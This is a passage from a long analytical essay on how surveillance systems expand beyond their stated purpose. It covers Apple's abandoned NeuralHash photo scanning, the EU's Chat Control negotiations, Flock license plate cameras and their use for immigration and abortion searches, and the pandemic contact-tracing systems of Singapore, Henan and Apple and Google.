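In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to do this for photos about to be uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Each iPhone would carry a disguised list of hashes, made with Apple's own perceptual hash, NeuralHash. Apple would include a hash only if at least two child protection organisations, under different governments, had supplied it. The phone would compare each photo with the list without learning the result, and would attach an encrypted record of the comparison to the upload. Apple could not open any of these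 records until an account had about 30 matches. Its staff would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos and report the user to NCMEC if the photos showed abuse.

Apple chose the threshold of 30 to keep accidental matches from exposing innocent people. In a test on 100 million ordinary photos, NeuralHash produced three false matches. To be safe, Apple assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, a person with 100,000 photos would have an average of 100,000 × 0.000001, or 0.1, false matches, and a nearly one in ten chance of at least one. If a single match were enough, a scan of 100 million such accounts would flag more than nine million innocent people. The chance of 30 accidental matches is negligible, and Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

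This calculation assumes that false matches are unrelated accidents. But forty nearly identical photos of one scene might all match, and an attacker could send someone 30 pictures designed to match. Programmers extracted NeuralHash from existing iPhones within about two weeks of the announcement. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, according to Abelson and colleagues, others had made harmless images that matched chosen hashes. Apple planned a second check on its servers using a different hash, and its reviewers would have recognized a harmless picture, so such attacks were more likely to waste the reviewers' time than to get someone arrested. Evasion looked harder to prevent. In one study that Abelson and colleagues cite, researchers could make almost invisible changes to 99.9 percent of images so that perceptual hashing no longer found them.

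The paper's main objection would apply even to a scanner that made no mistakes. Server scanning covers what people choose to upload, but a scanner on the phone can reach things they never share, such as notes and private photos. Apple's design checked only photos bound for iCloud, but the authors argue that extending it to other content would take little more than a longer list or a software update. They write that "only policy decisions" keep such a system from searching for other material that interests governments. Users couldn't check what was on the list, because the images behind it are illegal to possess.

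Apple replied that it "will refuse any such demands" from governments to add other images. It may well have meant this, but as Abelson and colleagues point out, a company that wants to keep selling phones in a country must eventually obey that country's laws. A later dispute shows how limited such a refusal can be. When the British government secretly ordered Apple in early 2025 to provide access to encrypted iCloud data, Apple declined to build a way in but stopped offering British users the strongest form of iCloud encryption.

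Apple postponed the scanning plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, on the day it announced end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. It gave its fullest explanation in August 2023, in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group that wanted Apple to revive the plan. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy, wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. He also wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and could create a desire to search other encrypted systems. Apple had thus accepted much of its critics' argument, including the concern about expansion that its earlier promise was meant to address.

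### Levy and Robinson's case for safer designs

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson replied to the critics in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They were senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its cyber security arm, but wrote in a personal capacity. They argued that critics treat client-side scanning as a single thing when its risks depend on the design and on the harm it is meant to prevent. Software that looks for signs of grooming, in which an adult befriends a child online to abuse them, might warn the child and let them decide whether to report the adult. For known images, they suggested that several independent child protection groups in different countries could compile the list, with technical checks to show that every phone had the same one. A government that wanted to add a protest photo would then have to corrupt several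 of these groups without anyone noticing. They saw no reason why scanning couldn't be done safely in many situations, though they agreed that the designs needed more work.

This is a good answer to the fear of secret additions. Abelson and colleagues describe how an attacker might alter a real abuse image so that its hash also matched that of a political photo, then get the image onto the list. With several groups compiling the list, the attacker would have to fool all of them, and reviewers would still see the political photo when they checked the matches.

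The design does less to prevent additions made openly. Suppose two countries pass laws requiring their child protection groups to add terrorist images. Both groups supply the hashes, every phone gets the same list, and the technical checks succeed. The scanner now searches private phones for terrorist material because two parliaments required it. Some people would welcome that, but the design wouldn't have prevented it, and the parliaments could add another category the same way.

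### The EU proposal and the temporary rule

EU privacy law normally stops messaging companies from examining private messages. In 2021 the EU made a temporary exception that let them scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse. In February 2024 negotiators agreed to extend it to 3 April 2026, Agence Europe reported.

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would have let authorities order a service to scan messages even if they were end-to-end encrypted, which would have required client-side scanning. The European Parliament rejected that part, as did the member states after years of negotiation, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). In November 2025 the member states agreed on a version without the duty to scan all private messages. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) object that it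 would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

Meanwhile the temporary exception was about to expire. Parliament was willing to extend it until August 2027, but only if searches for new images and grooming were limited to specific cases that someone had reported. The member states wanted to extend it unchanged, and the two sides failed to agree. On 26 March 2026 Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that Catherine De Bolle, head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern that same day about the effect on investigations.

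The exception expired on 3 April, and the next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning anyway (Agence Europe, *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*). They had good motives, and stopping would have left abuse images in circulation. But an expiry date is one of the few ways to force a legislature to reconsider a permission, and this one did not stop the scanning. The companies still had the software, the lists and the staff, and after five years of lawful scanning they saw the lapse as a failure by the EU.

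Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, used a procedural manoeuvre in the summer to get the exception back through Parliament, Rudl writes. The member states gave final approval on 23 July. The revived rule also covers grooming, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection* (2026). It exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The rule lasts until 3 April 2028, nearly seven years after the first temporary rule.

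The permanent law was still under negotiation in early December 2026. The main texts and positions differ on what companies may look for and whose messages they may search.

| Text or position | Content | Whose messages | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, May 2022 | Known images, new images, grooming | Users of a service that receives an order | Included |
| Temporary rule, July 2026 | Known images, new images, grooming | Any user, if the company chooses | Excluded |
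| At least nine member states, November 2026 | Known images, new images, grooming | Any user, if the company chooses | Provisionally excluded |
| Parliament, November 2026 | Known images only | Specific users, with a judge's approval | Excluded |

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, summarizes a leaked German diplomatic cable on the member states' positions. France and Hungary refused to drop grooming from the scope of scanning. Spain's representative said that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Commission said that legal uncertainty was keeping some companies from searching at scale. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2* that the member states' presidency said it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model of searches aimed at particular suspects.

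All of these texts are limited to child sexual abuse, and none would let a company search for political leaflets. Parliament's position sets the tightest limit, because a list of known images has definite contents at any moment. A search for new images or grooming depends on what the software has learned to recognize. To find grooming, the software has to process ordinary conversations, and engineers could retrain it to look for other kinds of talk. Parliament's version of the temporary rule tried to address this by requiring that text scanners detect only patterns that point to possible abuse and be unable to deduce what a message says. It is hard to see how software could tell an adult grooming a child from two teenagers flirting without coming fairly close to deducing what the messages say.

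The exclusion of encrypted messages also became less certain. A document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which held the presidency, had proposed removing explicit protection for encryption from the voluntary scanning rules. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning, according to Reuter (2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*), a longtime campaigner against the law. Member states' ambassadors discussed the proposal on 2 December, and negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December.

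### Other targets, including political material

Matching has spread to other content besides terrorist material. In October 2021 Abelson and colleagues predicted that courts might order on-device scanners to block intimate images shared without consent, and that copyright owners would follow. Two months later a British charity and Meta launched StopNCII, a service for adults who fear that someone will post their intimate pictures. The person's device computes the hash and sends only that to participating companies, so the picture stays private. Most people would welcome this extension of hash matching, which is voluntary. Copyright matching is older than PhotoDNA, since YouTube began fingerprinting videos for copyright owners in 2007.

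Evidence of political use comes mainly from China. In 2009 the Chinese government ordered that new computers come with Green Dam, which it advertised as a pornography filter. Abelson and colleagues write that it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Jeffrey Knockel and colleagues at the Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, found in *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) that the messaging app WeChat used hashes to censor politically sensitive images. These cases show that the technique works on political material, but they aren't examples of a narrow system being extended to politics, because the Chinese government already censored political content and wanted tools for doing it.

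No comparable evidence has emerged about the child protection lists in the United States or Britain. An independent audit of NCMEC's list, published in 2024, examined more than half a million images and videos and confirmed 99.99 percent of them as abuse material. The list had been in use for well over a decade by then, so a narrow list can stay narrow for a long time if a specialized body runs it and the law defines what belongs on it. GIFCT's list has neither advantage, and the manifestos and propaganda it covers are violent political material. Still, nothing public suggests that GIFCT's members have used it against peaceful political material.

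There is better evidence of pressure to search for other crimes. A 2020 resolution on encryption by the EU's member states mentioned terrorism and organized crime alongside child abuse. In July 2022, two months after the Commission proposed its law, Europol officials met Commission staff to discuss it. According to minutes that Balkan Insight published in *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation* (2023), Europol said other areas of crime would benefit from detection too. The Commission staff urged Europol to be realistic, given how sensitive the proposal already was.

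## License plate cameras bought town by town

License plate cameras spread across the United States as thousands of towns, school districts and homeowners' associations each bought a few. Because these purchases were small and separate, they caused much less argument than the EU's single law on scanning messages, which has been debated for more than four years.

### What the cameras record

An automated license plate reader photographs every vehicle that passes and turns the plate into searchable text. The leading American supplier is Flock Safety, which started in 2017. Its cameras usually stand on solar-powered poles near junctions, road entrances and car parks, according to Axios' *The growing fight over Flock cameras* (2026). Each takes six to 12 pictures of a passing vehicle. A ZDNET article quoted by beSpacific says the software also records the make, model, colour and direction of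 travel, along with details such as damage and bumper stickers. An officer who knows only that a robber left in a white pickup with a dented door can search for that description.

Police use the readings in two ways. The system can check each plate immediately against a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles, such as stolen cars, and alert officers to a match. It can also store every reading so that officers can later look up where a car has been. Only the second use requires keeping records of ordinary drivers. New Hampshire law allows alerts but prevents most later searches by requiring police to delete a reading within three minutes unless it matches a hotlist. Flock stored readings for 30 days by default until the company shortened the period in 2026.

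### From a town contract to a national search

Typically, a police chief asks a town council for some cameras to find stolen cars and missing people, and a sensible council could easily agree. The price is modest. Pflugerville, Texas, had an $87,500 contract, and school officials in Cleveland proposed paying $603,000 to renew 201 cameras, or $3,000 each.

A town council that approves license plate cameras doesn't vote on the network they can feed. According to the ACLU, Flock copies its customers' readings to its own servers and lets police search them nationwide. A department that wants to search other towns' readings this way has to share its own, so police have a strong reason to do so. They can usually start sharing by changing a setting, without going back to the council.

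By late 2025 more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies used the network, which scanned over 20 billion plates a month, according to Ban the Cams' *Police cameras track billions of license plates per month* (2025). The country has roughly 290 million registered vehicles, so each was scanned about 70 times a month on average, or more than twice a day.

Petrovich (2026) reports in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* that the city canceled its contract after a resident found that 459 outside agencies had searched its cameras 1.6 million times. Most of the officers who ran those searches probably had no interest in Pflugerville. A nationwide search checks every participating town's cameras, so one search can appear in thousands of towns' logs.

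Customs and Border Protection could search more than 80,000 Flock cameras under a pilot programme, and some police departments didn't know they were sharing data with it, according to Ban the Cams' *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* (2025). The ACLU (2025) found that Flock's default contract also lets the company share data with federal and local agencies for "investigative purposes", even if a department has restricted its data to its own officers. A council could therefore have checked its department's settings and still been wrong about who might see the data.

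### Evidence on crimes solved

Flock says its cameras aided about a million police investigations in 2025 and helped find about 10,000 missing people, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). But the count of aided investigations can include cases that a witness would have solved without the cameras.

In 2024 Flock published a study claiming that police use its technology to solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. Johnny Nhan, an academic who helped oversee the study, later told 404 Media that he would have "done things much differently". South Chicago ABC's *What The Flock Is That?* quotes him as saying that police records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics.

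Suppose a town solves 60 of 300 car thefts in the year before it buys cameras and 75 of 300 in the year after. Officers searched Flock's camera data in 50 of the 75 solved cases. Flock could say it helped solve 50 thefts, but the town solved only 15 more than before. If similar towns without cameras also solved ten more, the cameras' likely contribution is about five. Comparing towns that bought cameras early with similar towns that bought them later would give a much better estimate than counting searches.

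Individual cases can still be persuasive. Austin ended its Flock contract in June 2025. In May 2026 its Democratic mayor, Kirk Watson, said the technology could have helped police find three suspects in a shooting spree sooner. Stored readings are especially useful when police have a description of a car and a dangerous driver is still at large. But police seldom need old readings. Flock says about 90 percent of searches happen within a week of the data's collection.

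### What several dozen cameras reveal

One camera shows that a car was on a public road at a certain time, which anyone standing there could have seen. If a town has 40 cameras, an officer could look up a month of sightings of one resident's car.

| Camera | When it photographs the car | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only road out of a housing estate | Out at 7:40, back at 18:10, every weekday | The driver lives there |
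| Entrance to an industrial park | In at 7:55, out at 17:50, every weekday | The driver works there |
| Street beside a mosque | 13:00 and 14:10, four Fridays in a row | The driver worships there |

Over the month's 22 weekdays, these three cameras produce 96 sightings, and the other 37 cameras may add none. A week of records would be enough to show where the driver lives and works, because the daily pattern repeats five times. But it would include only one Friday, and that day's trip might have been a one-time errand. Shorter storage therefore hides weekly habits better than daily ones, unless someone searches every week and saves the results.

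The Supreme Court considered this kind of accumulation in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Without a warrant, the FBI had obtained 127 days of cell tower records containing 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter's phone. Earlier decisions had held that people can't expect privacy in a drive on public roads or in records they let a company keep. But Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a five-to-four majority, held that police generally need a warrant for such phone records. A long record can expose someone's family, political and religious ties even if no single point does, and police can use it to trace the past movements of a person nobody suspected at the time. The Court judged the records as a whole, which the reviewers in the five-system town failed to do. It also called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

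Lower courts have had to decide how many license plate cameras it takes to amount to a search under the Fourth Amendment. In 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts held that using four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod was not a search, but that using enough cameras in enough places could be. Norfolk, Virginia, has 176 cameras, which photographed Lee Schmidt, a retired veteran who sued the city, 526 times in about four and a half months, or roughly four times a day. In January 2026 a federal judge, Mark Davis, ruled for Norfolk, finding that its cameras did not capture enough to reveal the whole of a person's movements. The ruling was appealed, and the appeal also describes misuse of the cameras by Norfolk police, according to a headline listed in Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026).

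Four sightings a day is far fewer than Carpenter's 101, which helps the city. But Carpenter's records placed him only within an area that could cover several square miles, while a plate camera fixes a car at an exact spot. The driver in the table was also photographed about four times a day, and that was enough to identify a home, a workplace and a mosque. Counting cameras city by city also leaves out nationwide searches. Another case may address this more directly. In November 2025 the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued San Jose over warrantless police searches of plate data.

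### What the search logs show

Flock asks officers to give a reason for each search and keeps a log. Journalists and campaigners have obtained many of these logs through public records requests.

In May 2025, 404 Media examined the search log for Danville, Illinois, and found more than 4,000 searches that local police around the country had made for federal authorities, either on request or as an informal favour. Officers entered reasons such as "ICE" and "illegal immigration", but they could type anything, so the true number is probably higher. Searches mentioning ICE took place under both President Biden and President Trump, but every search that gave "immigration" as its reason came after Trump's inauguration, according to Common Dreams.

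ICE has no contract with Flock, but it has cooperation agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). Police can also help ICE without running a search. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) describes a hotlist, used by agencies across the country, that targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. Cameras flag listed plates automatically, so no officer enters a search reason in the log.

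In the best-known search, in May 2025, a sheriff's officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman's car and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Sheriff Adam King told 404 Media that her family feared she would bleed to death, and that his officers wanted to check on her safety and weren't trying to stop her leaving Texas. Documents published that October showed the officers had also opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her, and prosecutors said they could not. King's concern for her may have been sincere, but he had not mentioned the investigation. The search also reached cameras in Illinois, which had banned the use of its plate data to investigate abortions.

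Individual officers have also misused their access. In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, an internal investigation found that an officer had searched for a former partner more than 40 times. Crow's Nest's *ICE plans contractor analyst program* (2026) reports that police in Savannah, Georgia, fired an officer after her husband, an ICE agent, used her login. Flock argues that such cases show its auditing works. The ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* replies that nobody knows whether the audits catch 95 percent of offenders or 5 percent. A single search for an ex-wife, entered under a plausible case number, would be much harder to notice than 40 searches.

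### ICE's own plate checks

ICE can look up a car without Flock. It has a phone app that scans a plate and, within seconds, combines Motorola's records of where the car has been with Thomson Reuters' records of who owns it and where the owner lives, Biometric Update reports. Mobile Fortify does much of the same for faces.

In November 2026 The Atlantic reported that ICE officers were scanning license plates at random, despite DHS privacy rules. At the same time, ICE was moving to extend its contract for nationwide plate data, according to Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* (2026).

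ICE had broken DHS's rules on plate data before. In February 2014, DHS canceled a plan for a national plate-tracking system and required its privacy officers to vet any similar plan. *ICE twice breached privacy policy with license-plate database* (Dissent, 2014) reports that two months later, ICE bought a year's access to a commercial database for its Newark office without consulting those officers.

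Court records from Long Island show that checking plates in this way can lead to immigration arrests. Newsday reviewed about 400 cases in which immigrants challenged their detention. At least 84 involved people using cars, and about a quarter of those arrests followed a plate check. In one case, agents watching a shopping centre car park ran the Virginia plate on a tile installer's Jeep, found that he was an Ecuadorian citizen, and arrested him, all within 20 minutes. He said he had a work permit and protection from deportation, and a judge later freed him.

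These arrests depended on registration records and didn't require a history of each car's movements. New York bars ICE from the state's registration records, but agents could still look up cars registered in other states. The court records don't establish whether agents chose those cars on purpose. The Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants less immigration, defends the practice as ordinary policing, in which officers look for violators where they are likely to find them.

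### State limits, Flock's changes and canceled contracts

California has barred local police from giving plate data to federal or out-of-state agencies since 2015, but the Marin County sheriff agreed to stop only in 2022, after the ACLU and EFF sued. In 2026, public records still showed that at least 55 federal agencies had access to California readings through Motorola, according to Katz-Lacabe's *Federal Agencies Accessing Motorola License Plate Reader Data* (2026). Federal agencies can also install their own cameras, which a law on what local police may share doesn't cover. *Hidden license plate readers in San Diego, Imperial counties* (Ban the Cams, 2026) reports that EFF has identified more than 40 readers hidden in construction barrels and trailers in southern California, which EFF suspects belong to Customs and Border Protection and the Drug Enforcement Administration.

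In June 2025, Flock began trying to block forbidden searches by checking the reasons officers entered. Officers found that they could type "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead. The company then introduced a menu of acceptable reasons, but an officer could choose one whether or not it was true. These measures also made the logs less useful as evidence, because a fall in searches marked "immigration" might now mean only that officers had stopped using the word.

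In August 2026 Flock announced larger changes. It made case codes and its misuse-detection tool compulsory, and cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven. The shorter period is the most useful change because it works even if an officer lies about the reason for a search. But agencies can still keep data longer where the law allows, and a new "Evidence Mode" preserves data when an officer ties a search to a case number. The ACLU points out that if Evidence Mode saves everything searched, rather than just the relevant sightings, Flock could end up holding more data than before.

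Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026 (TechSpot, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, 2026). Removing the cameras can take longer than canceling the contract. Plymouth canceled its contract after the cameras wrongly flagged a motoring journalist. A month later the cameras were still up, and the police chief had unplugged them himself (Feder, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*, 2026).

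When a town leaves Flock, its own residents benefit most, because the cameras on their daily routes reveal the most about them, but the national network changes little. The 214 departures are about 4 percent of the roughly 5,000 communities where police were using Flock in 2025. Flock still reported more than 120,000 cameras that August, compared with the 80,000 that border agents could search a year earlier.

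Some places have also replaced Flock with a competitor. Denver moved to Axon, though with new rules on how long it keeps data and what it shares with federal authorities. But the council in Albany, California, let its Flock contract end and rejected a smaller one with Motorola, partly over fears about immigration enforcement, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026).

Nobody has published a count of searches across all these systems before and after the cancellations, so the total effect is unknown. Albany's decision must have reduced what police can look up about local drivers, and Denver's may have too if its new rules hold. Federal agents have probably lost little, since they can get data from Motorola, their own cameras or another town's police. The FBI was also seeking to buy nationwide access to plate readers in 2026, according to 404 Media's *The FBI Wants to Buy Nationwide Access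 to License Plate Readers*.

Some members of Congress want to ban Flock's cameras. The Week's *Tools of surveillance* reports that a narrower bill from Keith Self, a Texas Republican, would make federal agencies get a warrant before they access data from such cameras. A warrant requirement would be harder to avoid by switching suppliers than a ban on Flock's cameras, but its effect would depend largely on whether it also covered a local officer running a search as a favour to ICE.

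## Contact-tracing apps and health codes in the pandemic

In 2020 governments wanted to know whom people had been near, because someone with Covid-19 could infect others before feeling ill and couldn't name the strangers who had sat beside them on a bus. Many countries built phone-based tools within a few months of each other, for much the same purpose but with different designs and different rules on who could use the results. This came fairly close to being an unplanned experiment on function creep.

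### TraceTogether and the minister's promise

Singapore launched its app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Ahmed, Michelin and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, describe the method it used:

1. The user registers a phone number and other details with a government server.
2. The server sends the phone a series of temporary IDs, each valid for about 15 minutes. Only the server has the key that turns an ID back into a person.
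3. When two phones come close, they swap IDs over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Each stores the other's ID with the time and the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance.
4. If the user tests positive and agrees, the phone uploads the IDs it has collected.
5. The server decrypts them, looks up the phone numbers, and gives health officials a list of people to call.

The government later gave out small tokens that did the same job for people without a suitable phone. Phones and tokens erased each contact record after 25 days, and neither recorded locations. This kept the government from watching who met whom. But the government held the key, so it could turn the records on any device it obtained into a list of names.

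In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Singapore's contact-tracing app, said its data were "purely for contact tracing, period", according to WFAE's *Singapore Says COVID-19 Contact Tracing Data Can Be Requested By Police* (2021). He had overlooked Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets police order people to hand over anything needed for a criminal investigation. That power predated the app and Parliament had never exempted the data from it, so police could demand the data even though nobody had decided to widen the app's purpose.

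Mothership (2021) reports that Balakrishnan learned of his mistake in late October, after a member of the public asked him whether police could use the data in a murder case. His staff found that the police could, and that they had already requested the data once. The public learned this on 4 January 2021, when Desmond Tan, a home affairs minister, confirmed it in answer to an MP's question.

In the meantime, enrolment had risen from about 50 percent in early December to 70 percent on 21 December, according to the opposition leader, Pritam Singh (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*. About a fifth of the population therefore joined after the minister knew his assurance was wrong. The government had made 70 percent enrolment a condition for relaxing restrictions, and Singh told Parliament that some Singaporeans suspected officials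 of holding the news back until they reached that target. Balakrishnan said he had been discussing with cabinet colleagues whether to exempt the data.

The police had gained almost nothing from their power. According to Tan (2021) in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, their only request concerned a murder in May 2020, and the suspect's phone didn't have the app.

### Singapore's law of February 2021

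The Parliament of Singapore passed the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) as an urgent law on 2 February, one day after the government introduced it. The law allowed public agencies to use the data only for contact tracing, except that police could also use it for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. It overrode every other law, including Section 20. Anyone who received an improper order for the data could refuse it, and an official who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The law also covered SafeEntry, a check-in system that recorded the places people visited and kept those records on a government server.

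The minister could extend these protections to other tracing systems by order, but only Parliament could add to the list of crimes. During the debate, several members asked the government to let police use the data for other offences, such as molestation and crimes against vulnerable people. Tan agreed that the data would help solve those crimes but refused because they were less serious than the seven categories.

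Singh would have preferred to keep the original promise. He doubted that police needed the data when they already had cameras, witnesses and everything else on people's phones. His party still voted for the law because it gave police much less access than Section 20 had.

Few people left the programme. In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and 390,000 joined. *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reports that about 92 percent of residents over the age of six had enrolled by the end of April 2021. Enrolment is a poor measure of trust, though, because people needed the app or token to enter many shops and workplaces. Singh had heard of people who opened the app at the door and switched off Bluetooth once inside, which would have kept them enrolled but stopped the app from recording their contacts.

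The law also required agencies to delete the data once the minister decided that the systems were no longer needed. The health ministry stopped collecting Bluetooth records in April 2022, and by 1 February 2024 the government had deleted the remaining data and dismantled the servers, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). Police will indefinitely keep only the data from the May 2020 murder case, in case someone challenges the conviction. They would have had the same reason to keep data used in any other conviction, so this was probably the only conviction that relied on it.

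### Red codes for bank depositors in Henan

China's health codes controlled people's movements directly. An app gave each person a coloured code, which they had to show or scan to enter public places and use transport. A green code let them through. According to Sixth Tone, a red code was meant only for infected people and their close contacts. But officials could use the system to stop anyone, including for reasons other than infection.

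In spring 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. In June, depositors set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reports that several of them said their codes turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station. Some couldn't leave the station, according to the China scholar Patricia Thornton. Global Times reported at the time that local staff blamed database errors and that the city's hotline said the city had not issued the codes.

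But the city's anti-corruption authority soon found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 of whom had scanned a code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned a copy of a Zhengzhou code that someone had sent them. SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* attributes the decision to Feng Xianbin, a senior official on the city's political and legal affairs committee, and Zhang Linlin, head of the city's Communist Youth League. Both also held high positions in the city's pandemic command, and they had three others carry out the plan. The authorities dismissed Feng from his posts, demoted Zhang and gave the other three formal demerits.

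*Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud* (Cao, 2022) reports that Henan had rules on the use of health codes and that investigators were looking for breaches of them. The rules failed to prevent the abuse because the people running the system could set a code to red without a positive test or anyone else's approval. The rules probably helped to punish the abuse, but only after the depositors had complained publicly. The depositors could complain because they could see what had happened to them, unlike the drivers stopped in the United States after secret financial searches.

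The punishments may not have ended the practice. About two weeks later, in early July, more depositors found their codes had turned red. Many said the codes turned green again as soon as they called the city's hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). A phone call would not normally clear a code that had been set because of an infection.

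### How exposure notification avoided a central list

Apple and Google designed a system that warned people without telling a government whom they had met. It followed much the same approach as a design by a group of European academics, Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, who wanted a server that held nothing worth misusing or demanding in court. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) sets out the steps:

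1. Each day the phone creates a new random key and keeps it secret.
2. From that key it calculates a series of identifiers, one for each ten-minute interval, or 144 a day. It broadcasts the current one over Bluetooth and changes it roughly every 15 minutes, so that nobody can follow the phone by its signal.
3. Other phones nearby store the identifiers they hear.
4. If the user tests positive and agrees, the phone uploads its own daily keys for up to the last 14 days.
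5. Every participating phone regularly downloads the new keys, recalculates the identifiers, and checks whether it has heard any of them. If it has, and the contact was close and long enough, it warns its owner.

Fourteen keys produce 2,016 identifiers (14 × 144). If 1,000 people report a positive test on one day, each phone must check about two million identifiers against its own records, which a modern phone can do easily.

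The main difference from TraceTogether is in the fourth step. A TraceTogether user who tested positive uploaded the IDs their phone had received, which amounted to a list of their contacts. An exposure notification user uploaded the keys to the IDs their phone had sent, which don't reveal who received them.

Suppose a detective wants to know who was near a murder victim. With the victim's TraceTogether token and the government's help, the detective could get those people's names and phone numbers. Under the Apple and Google system, the victim's phone would hold only random numbers. The server couldn't link those numbers to people either, since it has no names and holds keys only from people who reported a positive test. The detective could try to extract the keys from a suspect's phone and check them against the numbers on the victim's phone, but only if there was already a suspect.

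### What health agencies gave up

Because contacts were kept off the server, health officials couldn't see them either. Officials didn't know whom the system had warned, so they couldn't phone those people, arrange tests or check that they were staying at home. Singapore rejected the Apple and Google system for this reason. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (2020), published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Balakrishnan explained that he wanted human tracers to be able to follow a chain of infection and find carriers without symptoms.

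Troncoso and colleagues deliberately left out support for epidemiological research, arguing that records of who was near whom can't establish who infected whom anyway. The records alone can't, but a tracer who has the names of the people listed, and can interview and test them, can often work out the order of infection.

The lack of data also made the apps hard to evaluate. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that little evidence existed on whether they worked, and a major reason was that states collected limited data from them, according to GCN (2021). States were also slow to give patients the codes they needed to send a warning. Still, Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the national app in England and Wales, which ran on the Apple and Google system, had prevented several hundred thousand infections in about three months. They compared areas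 with higher and lower use of the app. Singapore's government credited its digital tools with cutting the average time for contact tracing from four days to under one and a half, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of TraceTogether from that of SafeEntry.

The design also gave Apple and Google a great deal of power. Apple refused to let other contact-tracing apps use Bluetooth as freely as they needed, and TraceTogether worked unreliably on iPhones. Hoepman (2020), in *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework*, objects that the companies built tracing into the operating system, where it remained a "dormant functionality for mass surveillance" even on phones without a tracing app. Few people can remove part of an operating system the way they can delete an app. Hoepman also argues that the system did not technically prevent a health authority from building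 a central list, so users' privacy depended partly on the companies' terms. In Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy*, the companies promised that only public health authorities would use the system, and only for managing Covid-19. Users had to trust that promise much as Singaporeans had trusted their minister's, although Apple and Google would have had to change the software to break it.

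### Promise, statute and design compared

The systems differed most in how much someone had to do to put them to another use.

| System | Who could change the use | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether until February 2021 | Police | A written order from an officer of at least sergeant's rank, for a criminal investigation |
| TraceTogether after the law | Parliament | A new law, except for the seven categories of crime already open to police |
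| Henan health codes | Officials in the city's pandemic command | An instruction to their staff |
| Exposure notification | Apple and Google | New software on people's phones |

Singapore's statute appears to have held for the three years it was needed, and the government deleted the data as it required. But the statute never faced a serious test, such as a terrorist campaign or a new government hostile to it. Parliament passed it in two days and could have widened the uses it allowed just as quickly.

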